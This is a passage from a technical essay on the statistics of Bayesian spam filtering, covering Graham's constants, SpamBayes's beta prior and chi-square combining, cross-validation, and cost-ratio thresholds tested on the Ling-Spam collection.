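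Peters also guessed why Graham needed to double the ham counts. If Graham received twice as much ham as spam, a formula that assumed equal amounts would favour spam too much, and the doubling might correct for this. The guess was wrong. Graham told him by e-mail that the ratio in his inbox was close to 1 to 1, as Peters (2002), in *[Spambayes] Mozilla and summary of bayes calcs*, reported a month later.

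Graham said he left out the class prior because his share of spam fluctuated too much to predict anything. Fawcett cites a trial in which the daily share of spam in another person's mail ranged from 32% to 90% over a month, a nineteen-fold range in prior odds, and concludes that "No fixed prior will be correct." But leaving out the prior amounts to fixing it at 50%, so fluctuation alone is no reason to prefer that figure to another. A better defence is that 50% was close to the average for Graham's own mail. The assumption would not fit somebody who copied the program but whose mail was 20% spam.

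### Testing the constants on other mail

Peters had 20,000 ham messages from a Python discussion group and 13,750 spam messages from another source. He split them into five pairs of collections, trained the filter on each pair in turn and tested it on the other four. Under the user name tim_one (2002), in *classifier.py,1.6,1.7*, a note filed with a change to his program, he gives the number of different messages that the filter misclassified at least once with three weights for the ham counts:

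| Weight of ham counts | Ham blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no doubling) | 174 | 166 |
| 2 (Graham's value) | 23 | 337 |
| 3 | 5 | 702 |

Lowering the weight from 2 to 1 catches 171 more spam messages but blocks 151 more ham messages, which is worthwhile only for someone who thinks a blocked ham message is hardly worse than a missed spam message. Raising it from 2 to 3 saves 18 ham messages but lets through 365 more spam messages, or about 20 for each ham message saved. Of the three weights, Graham's 2 therefore gives the best result on this mail if a blocked ham message is between about 1.1 and 20 times as bad as a missed spam message, a range that includes his "order of magnitude". Someone who considers it 999 times as bad would prefer a weight of 3.

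Peters tried to add the class prior as well. His change reduced missed spam messages from 292 to 162 but raised blocked ham messages from 8 to 30 (tim_one, 2002, *classifier.py,1.7,1.8*). The experiment did not test the real share of spam as a prior, because the new formula corrected every word for the ratio of ham to spam, although the word probabilities already assumed equal numbers, as Peters points out in the same note. With 4,000 ham and 2,750 spam messages in each training set and sixteen words per message, this correction multiplied the odds of spam by about 276. A correct adjustment for the class prior would have reduced them by about 31%.

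Another of his measurements better shows how much the class prior matters. Using a 20% prior instead of 50% has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.973, because either way, a message needs odds of 36 to 1 under Graham's formula to be classified as spam. Peters (2002), in *[Python-Dev] The first trustworthy &lt;wink&gt; GBayes results*, calculates that a threshold of 0.975 would have avoided 2 false positives among 80,000 ham scores and let through 102 more spam messages among about 55,000 spam scores. (Each message has four scores, one from each filter that had not trained on it.) The prior determines whether Graham's "madam" message is classified as spam, but only about one spam message in 500 scored in the range where the prior would matter.

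The same data support Graham's remark that the exact threshold makes little difference. Fewer than 600 of the 135,000 scores were between 0.025 and 0.975. The filter's errors were often extreme, with 215 spam messages scoring below 0.025 and 21 ham messages scoring above 0.975. Moving the threshold between those two values would not have corrected any of these errors.

Peters also tested raising the value for unknown words from 0.2 to 0.5. According to SpamBayes' *Pre-Sourceforge ChangeLog*, this reduced missed spam by more than a third without a statistically significant increase in false positives. An unknown word at 0.2 can push a more informative word out of the fifteen or so that count, whereas one at 0.5 has no effect. The log gives 0.2 as Graham's value, so he may have changed it to 0.4 after first publishing the essay. Using sixteen words instead of fifteen made little difference.

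Constants are difficult to test separately because they may compensate for each other. Eric Raymond, who was working on a filter called bogofilter, wanted to see what happened if he removed the doubling. Peters warned that the doubling partly offset the missing class prior, so removing it could turn the missing prior into a problem. The SpamBayes developers started from Graham's formula, including what Anthony's *Background Reading* calls its "magic numbers" and "fuzz factors", and later replaced much of it.

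### Graham's results

In August 2002, Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages per 1,000 and had no false positives. He later added that he had measured false positives on about 4,000 legitimate messages. By the rule of three, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.075%. His ham collection also contained about 4,000 messages, and he doesn't say whether he tested the filter on the same messages it had learned from. If he did, the result is weaker evidence of how the filter would perform on new mail.

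Between 10 December 2002 and 10 January 2003, Graham received about 1,750 spam messages, and 4 got through his improved filter. Two of them used words that were common in his real mail, and a third consisted of neutral text and a link. The fourth scored 0.88, just under the threshold, and a class prior of 56% for spam would have caught it.

In the same month he had three false positives. Two were the company newsletters that he had never asked for. The third was a message from Egypt written entirely in capitals, which the filter misclassified as a Nigerian money scam. The original filter ignored capitals and would have let the message through, so an improvement to the filter had caused the mistake. Two more false positives, a notice about a delayed order and a party reminder, came from outside that month. They brought his total so far to five in about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%.

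Graham warned readers not to trust the 0.06% false positive rate. The sample was small, and five errors in 7,740 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.02% and 0.15%. He also thought he could fix the filter so that it would not repeat some of the errors. He regarded false positives as bugs, and the rate as mainly a measure of how many bugs remained. Only new mail could show whether such fixes had lowered the rate, because a programmer can always adjust a filter to pass five known messages.

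The rate also depends on what counts as a legitimate message. Graham left out the three misdirected messages he considered neither spam nor ham, and a reply from a bulk-mail company he had contacted while posing as a customer. Counting all four as errors would nearly double the rate, to 0.12%. If the 7,740 messages include the earlier 4,000, as his wording suggests, all five errors occurred in the last 3,740, a rate of 0.13%.

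He also had doubts about the figure for missed spam. Much of his spam came from companies that were easy to detect, and his real mail was full of programming terms that spam rarely contains. He got similar results on one other collection, but it contained only spam, so he could not measure false positives on it.

### Probabilities and points

Graham thought the real advantage of his approach was that "you know what you're measuring." Filters such as SpamAssassin look for particular features and add up points. He objected that nobody knows what the total means, and that even the developer can't say how many points the word "sex" should be worth. A probability may be wrong, he argued, but it is clear what it means and how to combine it with others. In his mail, "sex" indicated a 0.97 probability of spam and "sexy" 0.99. By Bayes' theorem, a message containing both, with no other evidence, had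 a 99.97% chance of being spam.

Graham's filter is also a points system if one takes logarithms, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. "Madam" is worth 4.6 points, "shortest" is worth −3.0, and a message needs more than 2.2 to count as spam. The difference is that his points come mostly from counting mail. The doubling is an exception, because Graham chose that number himself, and it takes 0.69 points off every word that isn't at a limit.

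Doubling the ham counts also changes what the probabilities mean. Without the doubling, Graham's 0.97 for "sex" would be about 0.985, so 0.97 is not the frequency in his mail even if spam and ham are equally common. The 99.97% also assumes that "sex" and "sexy" are independent. In his FAQ, Graham uses this pair of words to show how that assumption fails, and defends the method because it works well in practice.

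He is right, though, that people can check a probability. As Peters pointed out earlier in the thread about his test results, if a filter's probabilities are accurate, then on average one in 2,000 messages scored 0.9995 is not spam. Anyone with enough labelled mail can count how many of those messages are not spam. Peters added that "a group of nerds will do anything rather than face" the choice of the largest acceptable rate of false positives, which he considered more a social issue than a technical one.

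## SpamBayes: an explicit prior for rare words

Graham's program assumed a spam probability of 0.4 for a word until the word had occurred often enough, and then dropped the assumption completely. Gary Robinson, the head of the internet company Transpose, proposed a formula that shifts gradually from the assumption to the counts. The developers of SpamBayes, an open-source filter that grew out of Tim Peters's tests of Graham's method, adopted Robinson's formula in the autumn of 2002. SpamBayes's prior for words consists of two numbers, which anyone with mail sorted into spam and non-spam can change and test.

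### Robinson's formula

Robinson starts from a simpler version of Graham's word probability. He counts the messages that contain a word, not its occurrences, and leaves out the doubling of ham counts. If b is the share of spam messages that contain the word w, and g is the share of ham messages that contain it, then:

p(w) = b / (b + g)

Like Graham's figure, this is the probability that would apply if half of all mail were spam. Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, justifies ignoring the real share by arguing that a filter should judge a message by its own characteristics, however much spam the recipient gets. Peters, quoted by Robinson (2002) in *First result from Gary Robinson's ideas*, had a more practical reason. He expected users to train the filter on all their spam and neglect to add ham, so the proportions in the training mail would be a poor guide to those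 in the inbox.

If a word has occurred in exactly one message, and that message was spam, p(w) is 1. Nobody would conclude that every future message with the word will be spam. Robinson's formula therefore replaces p(w) with:

f(w) = (s·x + n·p(w)) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the probability assumed for a word with no data, and s is the strength of that assumption. The result, f(w), is a weighted average of x and p(w), with weights s and n. For a new word, n is 0 and f(w) equals x. As n grows, f(w) moves towards p(w).

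### Deriving it from a beta prior

Robinson compares the messages that contain a word to tosses of a coin that may be biased. Let θ be the unknown probability that such a message is spam. If q of n messages are spam, and the messages are independent of one another, the probability of that result is proportional to:

θ^q × (1 − θ)^(n − q)

Statisticians call data of this kind binomial: a fixed number of trials, each with two possible outcomes. A Bayesian also needs a prior for θ, which means a curve showing how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is before any counting. The beta distribution is a convenient family of such curves. It has two parameters, u and v, and its height at θ is proportional to:

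θ^(u − 1) × (1 − θ)^(v − 1)

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the probability of the data. The exponents add up, so the result is another beta curve, with u + q in place of u and v + n − q in place of v. The mean of a beta curve is its first parameter divided by the sum of both, which here gives:

(u + q) / (u + v + n)

This is the probability that the next message containing the word will be spam. The prior has the same effect as u imaginary spam messages and v imaginary ham messages. Robinson then substitutes s for u + v, s·x for u, and n·p(w) for q, which gives f(w).

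The last replacement is exact only if the training mail contains equal amounts of spam and ham. When Robinson first proposed the formula, he told the SpamBayes mailing list that a binomial with a beta prior did not justify it, but that it made sense anyway. His article derives the formula using n·p(w) as an approximation.

The approximation can be poor. Peters (2003), in *Give up on experimental_ham_spam_imbalance_adjustment?*, imagines a filter with 30,000 ham and 100 spam messages, in which the word "fudge" occurs in 100 ham messages and one spam message. That is 0.33% of the ham and 1% of the spam, so p(w) is 0.75. With n = 101, the formula gives the same result as if about 76 of the 101 messages had been spam, although only one was. Without that spam message, f(w) would fall from 0.749 to 0.002 with SpamBayes's settings. The estimate depends on one message, even though a large n usually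 means that an estimate is reliable.

### How quickly data outweigh the prior

The table shows f(w) for a word that has occurred only in spam, with x = 0.5. SpamBayes uses s = 0.45 by default, and Robinson suggested starting with s = 1.

| Messages with the word (n) | s = 0.45 | s = 1 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.75 | 0.545 |
| 10 | 0.978 | 0.955 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.955 |

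The prior and the counts have equal weight when n equals s. Someone who sets s to 10 therefore needs ten times as many messages to reach the same conclusion as someone who sets it to 1. When s is 0.45, a single message has more than twice the weight of the prior.

Suppose two designers both use s = 1, but one sets x to 0.2 and the other to 0.8. After one spam message containing the word, their estimates are 0.6 and 0.9. After a hundred, the estimates are 0.992 and 0.998. These probabilities are close, but the corresponding odds are 125 to 1 and 504 to 1, and the second designer's odds will stay about four times the first's however many more spam messages arrive. If a word has never occurred in ham, the prior is the only basis for estimating how often it will. For words that occur in both kinds of mail, the disagreement fades as messages accumulate. With 90 spam messages and 10 ham messages,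 the two designers' odds are 8.4 to 1 and 8.9 to 1.

The choice of s also expresses a belief about words in general, even when s is low enough for data to outweigh it easily. With s = 10 and x = 0.5, the beta curve peaks in the middle, implying that most words are about equally common in spam and ham. With s = 2, the curve is flat. Below 2, it is highest at the two ends, implying that most words occur mainly in one kind of mail. (With s = 1, it is the Jeffreys prior.) SpamBayes's value of 0.45 implies that about 55% of words have a spam probability below 0.05 or above 0.95.

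### Most words are rare

A word like "free" soon occurs so often that the prior hardly affects its score, but most entries in a filter's database are too rare for that. Montanaro (2003), in *How low can you go?*, quotes a count from Peters, who was testing a version of SpamBayes that recorded pairs of words as well as single words. After training on 190 messages, it had 51,378 features, 89% of which had occurred only once. Montanaro's own database, built from 1,089 messages, had 198,747 features, 80% of which had occurred only once. Including pairs of words inflates these figures. Earlier that year, Montanaro (2003), in *Back to language issue (long)*, reported that deleting features that had occurred only once cut his database roughly in half.

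The prior still matters as mail accumulates, because new mail keeps bringing in new words. Jim Bublitz, who joined a discussion between Peters and Robinson (2002) on the SpamBayes list, counted 169,378 distinct words in 24,000 messages. Of these, 89.1% had occurred only in spam or only in ham, so counting alone would give each of them a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

Many text classifiers ignore rare words, as Graham's did. Peters (2003) reports in *How low can you go?* that the SpamBayes developers kept them because doing so gave slightly better results in tests. Robinson's formula also let them drop Graham's limits of 0.01 and 0.99. With SpamBayes's settings, the formula gives 0.935 and 0.9998 for Graham's two words that occurred 3 and 1,223 times in spam, if each occurrence was in a different message.

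The effect on any one message may be small, since messages consist largely of common words. Peters (2003), in *Watch out for digests*, looked up how SpamBayes had scored a message he was answering. The message's subject line contained "Watch", which had appeared in the subject line of one earlier message, a spam. The prior reduced the word's probability from 1 to 0.845, but "Watch" was still the strongest sign of spam in the message. The other words were such strong evidence of ham that the overall score was 0.0005.

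SpamBayes also ignores any word with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. With x = 0.5, a word leaves that range after a single occurrence if s is below 4, and after three if s = 10.

### Combining random numbers

A filter also has to combine the word probabilities into a score for the message. In October 2002, Peters compared Graham's method of doing this with one that Robinson had proposed. He drew 50 random numbers between 0 and 1, treated them as the word probabilities of a message, and scored it with each method. He repeated this 5,000 times.

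Graham's formula scored 2,051 of the 5,000 sets below 0.05 and 2,081 at 0.95 or more, leaving only 17% in between. The scores are so extreme because the formula adds the words' log-odds. Fifty random values partly cancel, but their sum still has a standard deviation of about 13, and a score between 0.05 and 0.95 requires a sum between −2.9 and +2.9.

Robinson's formula scored all the random sets between 0.35 and 0.65. It used geometric means, which depend on the average strength of the words and not on how many there are. That prevents false confidence, but it also means real evidence has little effect. When Peters added 50 values of 0.99 to each random set, the mean score rose only to 0.70. In practice, ham and spam scores were so close together that the best threshold differed from one person's mail to another's and shifted as the filter learned from more messages, and Peters wanted a method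 between the two formulas.

### Chi-square combining and the "unsure" band

Robinson then suggested a fuller version of his idea, based on a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for combining the results of separate studies. If n numbers are independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1, then −2 times the sum of their natural logarithms follows a known curve, the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. Let Q(y, 2n) be the probability that a value from this distribution is at least y. SpamBayes calculates:

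S = 1 − Q(−2 × sum of ln(1 − f(w)), 2n)

H = 1 − Q(−2 × sum of ln f(w), 2n)

score = (1 + S − H) / 2

S is close to 1 when the evidence of spam is strong, and H is close to 1 when the evidence of ham is strong. (In Robinson's article the same letters stand for 1 − S and 1 − H, so low values there mean strong evidence.) The filter needs both because logarithms change much more near 0 than near 1, so H responds mainly to words typical of ham and S mainly to words typical of spam. For a message with only one word, S is f(w), H is 1 − f(w), and the score is f(w).

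The chi-square method differs most from Graham's when a message contains strong evidence of both kinds, as when someone forwards spam to a friend with comments. Suppose a message has ten words at 0.99 and eight at 0.01. Multiplying the odds gives 99 × 99, or 9,801, to 1 in favor of spam, which is a probability of 0.9999. The chi-square method gives S = 0.999999 and H = 0.9998, so the score is 0.5001.

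Peters ran the random-number test on the new method too. The table shows the share of sets that scored 0.95 or higher, first for purely random sets and then for sets with extra values of 0.99.

| Values of 0.99 added | Graham | Robinson's first method | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.6% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 1 | 56.4% | 0% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 0% | 40.2% |

For random sets, the chi-square scores were spread almost evenly from 0 to 1. This surprised Peters, who had expected most of them to be near 0.5. He was then calculating the score as S / (S + H). Rob Hooft, another developer, introduced the formula given above, which handles weak evidence better. If S is 0.01 and H is 0.0001, for instance, there is hardly any evidence either way. The old formula still gives 0.99, while Hooft's gives 0.505.

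Robinson cited a 1971 theorem that, under certain conditions, no method is more sensitive than Fisher's method. Peters doubted that the theorem was relevant. Fisher's method tests the hypothesis that a message's word probabilities are evenly distributed, which is true of hardly any real message, so he saw little reason to care about rejecting it. Robinson agrees in his article that the hypothesis is almost certainly false, and says the method assumes it only in order to reject it. He argues that this is why the method doesn't need words to be independent, whereas naive Bayes does. He adds that nobody knows whether this explains the method's better test results.

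The method is not Bayesian, and its score is not a probability of spam. Peters (2003), in *a question about bayes approach*, writes that the only Bayesian part of SpamBayes is the two lines of code that calculate f(w). He found this ironic because Graham's filter is Bayesian in how it combines the words but not at that earlier step.

SpamBayes has two thresholds and labels messages that score between them "unsure" for the user to check. In *spamprob combining*, Peters (2002) tested the filter on 20,000 ham and 14,000 spam messages. With a single threshold of 0.70, it blocked 3 ham messages and missed 11 spam messages. Robinson's earlier method blocked 2 and missed 11, but only with a carefully chosen threshold. With the new method, only 26 of the 34,000 messages scored between 0.50 and 0.80, and a user who checked them by hand would have found 9 of the 14 errors. Graham's formula gave nearly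 all its mistakes scores of almost exactly 0 or 1, so a user could not have found them this way.

Peters had chosen the range from 0.50 to 0.80 after a smaller run that included some of the same difficult messages, so it might not fit new mail quite as well. Before the chi-square method existed, Robinson had also worried that a middle category might give people a false sense of security, because they might check only the doubtful messages and miss the occasional legitimate one with an extreme score. Two of the three blocked ham messages in this test had extreme scores. One quoted a Nigerian scam in full and scored above 0.9999999, and the other was a short question followed by a long signature that the sender's employer had added.

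Anthony writes that users, too, usually found "unsure" messages hard to categorise. A typical example was the first advertising e-mail from a company the user did business with.

Other filters also used Robinson's work. The source file *prob.c* in Relson and Andree's bogofilter has parameters named after his s and x. SpamAssassin, the points-based filter that Graham had criticised, gained a Bayesian component that uses the chi-square method.

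### No change without a test

The SpamBayes developers accepted a change to the program only if tests showed that it improved the results. Anthony Baxter restated this rule in March 2003, when people were proposing ways to catch a new trick, writing that an untested change "does _not_ belong in the code base" (quoted in Moore, 2003, *full o' spaces*). In the same discussion, Peters (2003, *full o' spaces*) explained that the rule was necessary because people who think of a way to catch a spam message they have seen tend to forget that their idea will also penalise some ham and change the number of unsure messages.

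The preferred test was cross-validation. The developer divides the sorted mail at random into, say, ten sets, trains the filter on nine and tests it on the tenth, repeating this until each set has been the test set once. The filter therefore classifies every message without having trained on it. In Peters's full test, each round used 18,000 ham and 12,600 spam messages for training and the remaining 2,000 and 1,400 for testing. The developer then makes the change, repeats all ten rounds and compares the results with the earlier ones round by round. A change that helps a little in most rounds and never hurts is more convincing than one with the same average effect but widely varying results. Peters used the phrase "a recipe for random thrashing" for accepting or rejecting changes after a single run on one collection, as he had seen other projects do.

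In early September 2002, before the project adopted cross-validation, Peters used a similar test with 20 runs. In one change, he made the filter record a brief note about the very long strings of characters it skipped. Missed spam fell in 19 of the 20 runs and stayed the same in the other, and the number of different spam messages missed fell from 336 to 302, with no effect on ham. His comment in SpamBayes' change log was "Don't ask me why this helps". The next day he broke the rule by removing HTML codes from plain-text messages "on principle", whatever the effect on the results. The filter then caught 8 more spam messages and blocked one more ham message.

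Many ideas that seemed certain to help made no difference or made things worse. Anthony gives "Stupid beats smart" as about the only general rule that kept emerging, meaning that an elaborate way of extracting clues from a message often did worse than taking everything. But special treatment of web addresses immediately halved the amount of missed spam, and the developers got their best results by discarding most HTML codes. These codes tend to occur together, so a filter that counted each one as separate evidence overestimated the probability that legitimate HTML messages were spam.

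Cross-validation cannot detect a fault that affects all ten sets. Peters's ham and spam came from different sources. According to Debian's *README DEVEL*, the project's guide for developers, the spam was a collection that Bruce Guenter had put online. When Peters included recipients' addresses in the filter's input, "bruceg" became one of its two most frequently used clues. The filter had learned to recognise Guenter's mail, which would have produced excellent test results but been useless to anyone else. Other testers combined new spam with old ham and got a filter that treated the year 2001 in the date line as evidence of ham. Peters found such faults by listing the words that most often affected the scores and checking whether they made sense.

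Repeated testing on the same messages also makes the results look better than they would on new mail, because each accepted change tunes the filter a little more closely to those messages. Other developers' trials on their own mail provided some protection. Peters's collection eventually stopped being useful for finding improvements. *Experimental Ham/Spam imbalance setting* (Peters, 2003) reports that by May 2003 the filter missed none of the spam in the collection and blocked only about six ham messages, all of which Peters considered hopeless.

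### Tuning the prior

The developers tested different values of s and x. Robinson writes that the values come from testing, and that s = 1 and x = 0.5 are reasonable starting points. Peters (2002) summarises the results up to November 2002 in a comment in the program's settings file, *Options.py*. Setting s to 0, which means trusting the counts completely, was "a disaster". The best reported values of s were all near 0.4, and nobody had improved the results by moving x away from 0.5. Peters had also measured the average probability of all the words in three well-trained filters and found it to be between 0.51 and 0.55.

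Later that month, Justin Mason, who was working on SpamAssassin, tried many combinations of s and x on 3,000 messages. The best two were x = 0.53 with s = 0.05 and x = 0.69 with s = 0.32. Peters (2002), in *robinson f(w) equation*, summarises the first pair as "it's about 50-50, but don't pay much attention to it". Hooft had also run an automatic search, which gave an x slightly above 0.5 and an s well below 0.45.

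These settings imply different beliefs about a word that has occurred once, in spam. Mason's two best combinations give it spam odds of about 44 to 1 and 12 to 1, while SpamBayes's default gives 5.4 to 1. Peters warned against reading much into small differences between combinations. If Mason's measure counted a blocked ham message as ten errors, as SpamBayes's did, one or two odd messages could determine which combination came out best. The tests clearly ruled out using no prior, but they gave much weaker evidence about which prior to use.

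Robinson had also suggested calculating x from the training mail, as the average probability of all its words. For Mason's mail this gave 0.32, which did badly and worked less well than an assumed value of 0.5. Peters suspected that Mason had twice as much ham as spam, although Mason had written the reverse. Words found only in ham would then outnumber words found only in spam and pull the average down to about one third. If so, the calculated value reflected how Mason had assembled his collection.

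A setting could also do well in tests and still fail in use. One experimental option gave less weight to the counts when the training mail contained far more ham than spam, or the reverse. In Peters's "fudge" example without the single spam message, it raises f(w) from 0.002 to 0.287, a much more cautious estimate. The option improved results in some tests on unbalanced mail. But those tests trained a filter once and then had it classify hundreds or thousands of messages, whereas real users corrected it after every small batch. With the option on, users who kept adding the kind of mail they already had too much of saw almost no effect and became frustrated. In September 2003, Peters concluded that the option probably didn't work in real life, and asked users of the Outlook version to turn it off for a week.

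The developers had done no research on databases of fewer than 200 messages, and had looked at very unbalanced ones only late in the project. The prior matters most in such databases, because nearly every word is rare. In May 2003, a user with about 40 ham and 150 spam messages called the number of unsure messages tolerable and did not expect to do better. Peters replied that lowering s might help a lot or hurt a lot, that he could argue plausibly for either, and that nobody had tested it.

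## Ling-Spam, 2000: one filter scored under three cost assumptions

The SpamBayes developers counted one blocked ham message as ten errors when they compared settings, and a different weight could have led them to different settings. Decision theorists express such preferences as a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is. Spam filter researchers usually use costs instead, which are utilities with the sign reversed. Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested the same kind of naive Bayes filter under three assumptions about costs, on a collection of mail they made public.

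### From the cost ratio to the threshold

Let a missed spam message cost 1 and a blocked ham message cost λ, and let correct decisions cost nothing. A message has probability p of being spam. If the filter blocks it, the filter is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is λ(1 − p). If the filter delivers it, the expected cost is p. Blocking is therefore cheaper on average when:

p > λ(1 − p)

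Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives p / (1 − p) > λ, which means that the odds of spam must exceed the cost ratio. Solving for p gives the threshold t:

p > t, where t = λ / (1 + λ)

Cost ratios of 1, 9 and 999 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.999.

With a class prior of 50%, the invented message "Free prize draw Monday" had odds of 15 to 1 of being spam, or a probability of 0.9375. At λ = 9, the expected loss is 9 × 0.0625 = 0.56 from blocking it and 0.94 from delivering it, so the filter should block it. At λ = 999, the probability of spam is the same, but the expected loss from blocking rises to 62.4, so the filter should deliver the message.

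Correct decisions may also have costs, such as the time spent glancing at a junk folder. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows that multiplying all the costs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the best decision, so it doesn't matter whether someone thinks of them as minutes, money or annoyance. With two classes, a single number is enough to set the threshold.

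The same rule is still used today, but it is easy to confuse the cost ratio with the threshold. In an example from the guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, published by the software library scikit-learn, lending to a bad borrower is five times as costly as turning away a good one. The guide gives the cost ratio, 1/5, as the threshold for refusing a loan, but the threshold should be 1/6.

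A filter blocks a message if prior odds × likelihood ratio > λ, where λ is the cost ratio. A person with a spam prior of 50% and a cost ratio of 9 blocks a message when its likelihood ratio is above 9. So does a person with a spam prior of 20% and a cost ratio of 2.25, because the prior odds are then 1 to 4. The two filters make the same decisions, so nobody could tell from those decisions which person owned which filter. But counting the incoming mail can show that the 20% prior is wrong, while it can't show that about the 2.25 cost ratio, which describes what its owner wants.

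### Deleting a message or asking for it again

The figure of 999 comes from the threshold of 0.999 that Sahami and colleagues used. Androutsopoulos and colleagues consider it reasonable for a filter that deletes blocked messages, since most users would find losing a legitimate message unacceptable. If deleting one spam message takes three seconds, this figure makes losing a legitimate message roughly as bad as spending 50 minutes deleting spam.

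A filter could instead return a blocked message and ask the sender to resend it to a private, unfiltered address. To keep out automatic replies, the request could include a riddle such as "Include in the subject the capital of France." Resending is more work than deleting a spam message, so the paper uses λ = 9 for this case. If the recipient doesn't care about the sender's extra work, even λ = 1 may be acceptable.

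The arguments for 9 and for 1 differ only over whether a minute of the sender's time matters as much as a minute of the recipient's. Timing how long it takes to resend a message can't settle that.

*Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, a fuller account of the same experiments by Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, connects λ = 1 with a different use, in which the filter only flags suspected spam and leaves it in the mailbox. Neither error is then much worse than the other.

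### The Ling-Spam collection

Publishing someone's mailbox would violate the privacy of everyone who had written to it. The researchers therefore took 2,412 legitimate messages from the public archives of the Linguist list, a linguistics mailing list whose moderators keep out spam. They added 481 spam messages that one of them had received, after removing attachments, HTML codes and duplicates from the same day. They called the collection Ling-Spam.

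The ham covers a narrower range of subjects than most people's mail, though it includes job advertisements, software announcements and some heated replies. As in Peters's collection, the ham and the spam come from different sources, so a filter may partly learn to tell the sources apart. The researchers considered their results preliminary for personal mail and more directly relevant to filters for unmoderated mailing lists.

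The team ranked single words by mutual information and tried 14 vocabulary sizes, from 50 to 700 words in steps of 50. They also tried the filter with and without a lemmatizer, which reduces words to their base forms ("earning" becomes "earn"), and with and without a stop-list, which removes the 100 most common English words. They tested all 56 resulting versions at each threshold using ten-fold cross-validation.

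### The total cost ratio

Without a filter, the user deletes every spam message by hand at a cost of 1 each. If N_S is the number of spam messages, the total cost is N_S. With a filter, the user pays 1 for each missed spam message and λ for each blocked ham message. The total cost ratio divides the first total by the second:

total cost ratio = N_S / (λ × false positives + false negatives)

A ratio of 4 means the filter reduces the cost to a quarter. If the ratio is below 1, the user would be better off with no filter.

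Accuracy percentages are much harder to interpret. If each ham message counts 999 times, using no filter is 99.980% accurate on Ling-Spam, because no ham is blocked. One version of the filter is 99.912% accurate, which looks almost as good, but its weighted error rate is more than four times as high.

The paper reports percentages, from which the numbers of errors follow:

| λ | Version of the filter | Ham blocked | Spam missed | Cost with the filter | Total cost ratio |
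|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 words, lemmatizer and stop-list | 2 | 83 | 85 | 5.66 |
| 9 | 100 words, lemmatizer and stop-list | 2 | 104 | 122 | 3.94 |
| 999 | 200 words, neither | 2 | 126 | 2,124 | 0.23 |
| 999 | 300 words, lemmatizer only | 0 | 175 | 175 | 2.75 |

At λ = 9, the two blocked legitimate messages count as 18 errors and the 104 missed spam messages as 104. The ratio is 481 / 122 = 3.94, so the filter cuts the error total by about three quarters. At λ = 999 without the lemmatizer, the two blocked messages count as 1,998 errors and the 126 missed ones as 126. The ratio is 481 / 2,124 = 0.23, so the filter is worse than no filter, even though it blocks the same number of legitimate messages as at λ = 9.

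The versions in the first two rows differ only in their thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 let through 21 more spam messages and did not reduce the number of ham messages blocked. Someone with a cost ratio of 9 would therefore have done better on this mail with the lower threshold, which gives 481 / 101 = 4.76. The threshold rule minimises the expected cost only if the filter's probabilities are accurate, and with only two ham messages blocked, chance also has a large effect on the result.

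The counts also show the cost ratio at which a filter stops being worthwhile. The filter saves 1 for every spam message it catches and loses λ for every ham message it blocks, so it helps as long as λ is below the ratio of spam caught to ham blocked. That limit is 377 / 2, or about 189, for the version in the second row and 355 / 2, or about 178, for the version in the third.

### Why the result at λ = 999 depended on one setting

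Ling-Spam has only 481 spam messages, so at λ = 999 blocking one ham message counts for more than letting all the spam through. A filter that caught every spam message but blocked one ham message would score 481 / 999 = 0.48, so only a filter that blocked no ham could score above 1.

The filter managed this with the lemmatizer and exactly 300 words, but at no other vocabulary size. Androutsopoulos and colleagues doubted that anyone could find the right number of words so precisely in real use. The paper gives the successful version a ratio of 2.86, calculated from rounded percentages; the counts give 2.75. At λ = 1 and λ = 9, the ratio was above 1 for every vocabulary size.

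They then varied the amount of training mail. At λ = 999 the ratio rose above 1 only when the filter trained on all the available mail, and they saw no good reason to assume it would stay above 1 with more.

A t-test nevertheless found the 300-word version significantly better than no filter at λ = 999. The test compared results across the ten parts of the collection. The filter had blocked no ham in any of them, so the results could not be used to estimate how often it would make that error, which matters most. The researchers had also picked this version because it did best on the same messages.

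The corpus had too few ham messages to show that the filter was worth using at λ = 999. The 300-word version caught 306 spam messages, so to be worth using it must block fewer than about 0.3 ham messages in 2,412, or one in 7,900. By the rule of three, blocking none in 2,412 shows only that the true rate is probably below one in 800. Showing that the rate was low enough would take about 24,000 ham messages with none blocked. A higher cost ratio therefore also increases the amount of evidence needed to justify a filter.

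The paper concludes that the filter is not viable if it deletes blocked messages, but that it makes a stable and significant contribution with a safeguard such as asking the sender to resend. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) reports further tests that supported this. One of the team supplied 618 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from their own mail, with numbers in place of the words to protect privacy. The team kept at most five legitimate messages from each sender, assuming that the user would by then have added a regular correspondent to a list of trusted addresses. The best ratios were 4.95 at λ = 1 and 2.83 at λ = 9. At λ = 999 no version scored above 0.15, and the best one blocked three legitimate messages.

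Changing the cost ratio can also change which filter is best. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* compares naive Bayes with a memory-based program, which classifies a message by finding the most similar messages in its memory. At λ = 9, naive Bayes scored 3.82 and a version of the memory-based program using the two nearest distances scored 2.38. At λ = 999, Androutsopoulos and colleagues preferred the memory-based program because its score stayed above 1 for several neighbouring vocabulary sizes, although its best score was only 2.22.

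*Stacking classifiers for anti-spam filtering of e-mail*, a later paper on the same collection, considers only λ = 1 and λ = 9 because naive Bayes had been unstable at λ = 999. This makes filters easier to compare, but the results don't cover people whose filters delete mail.

### What the data leave open

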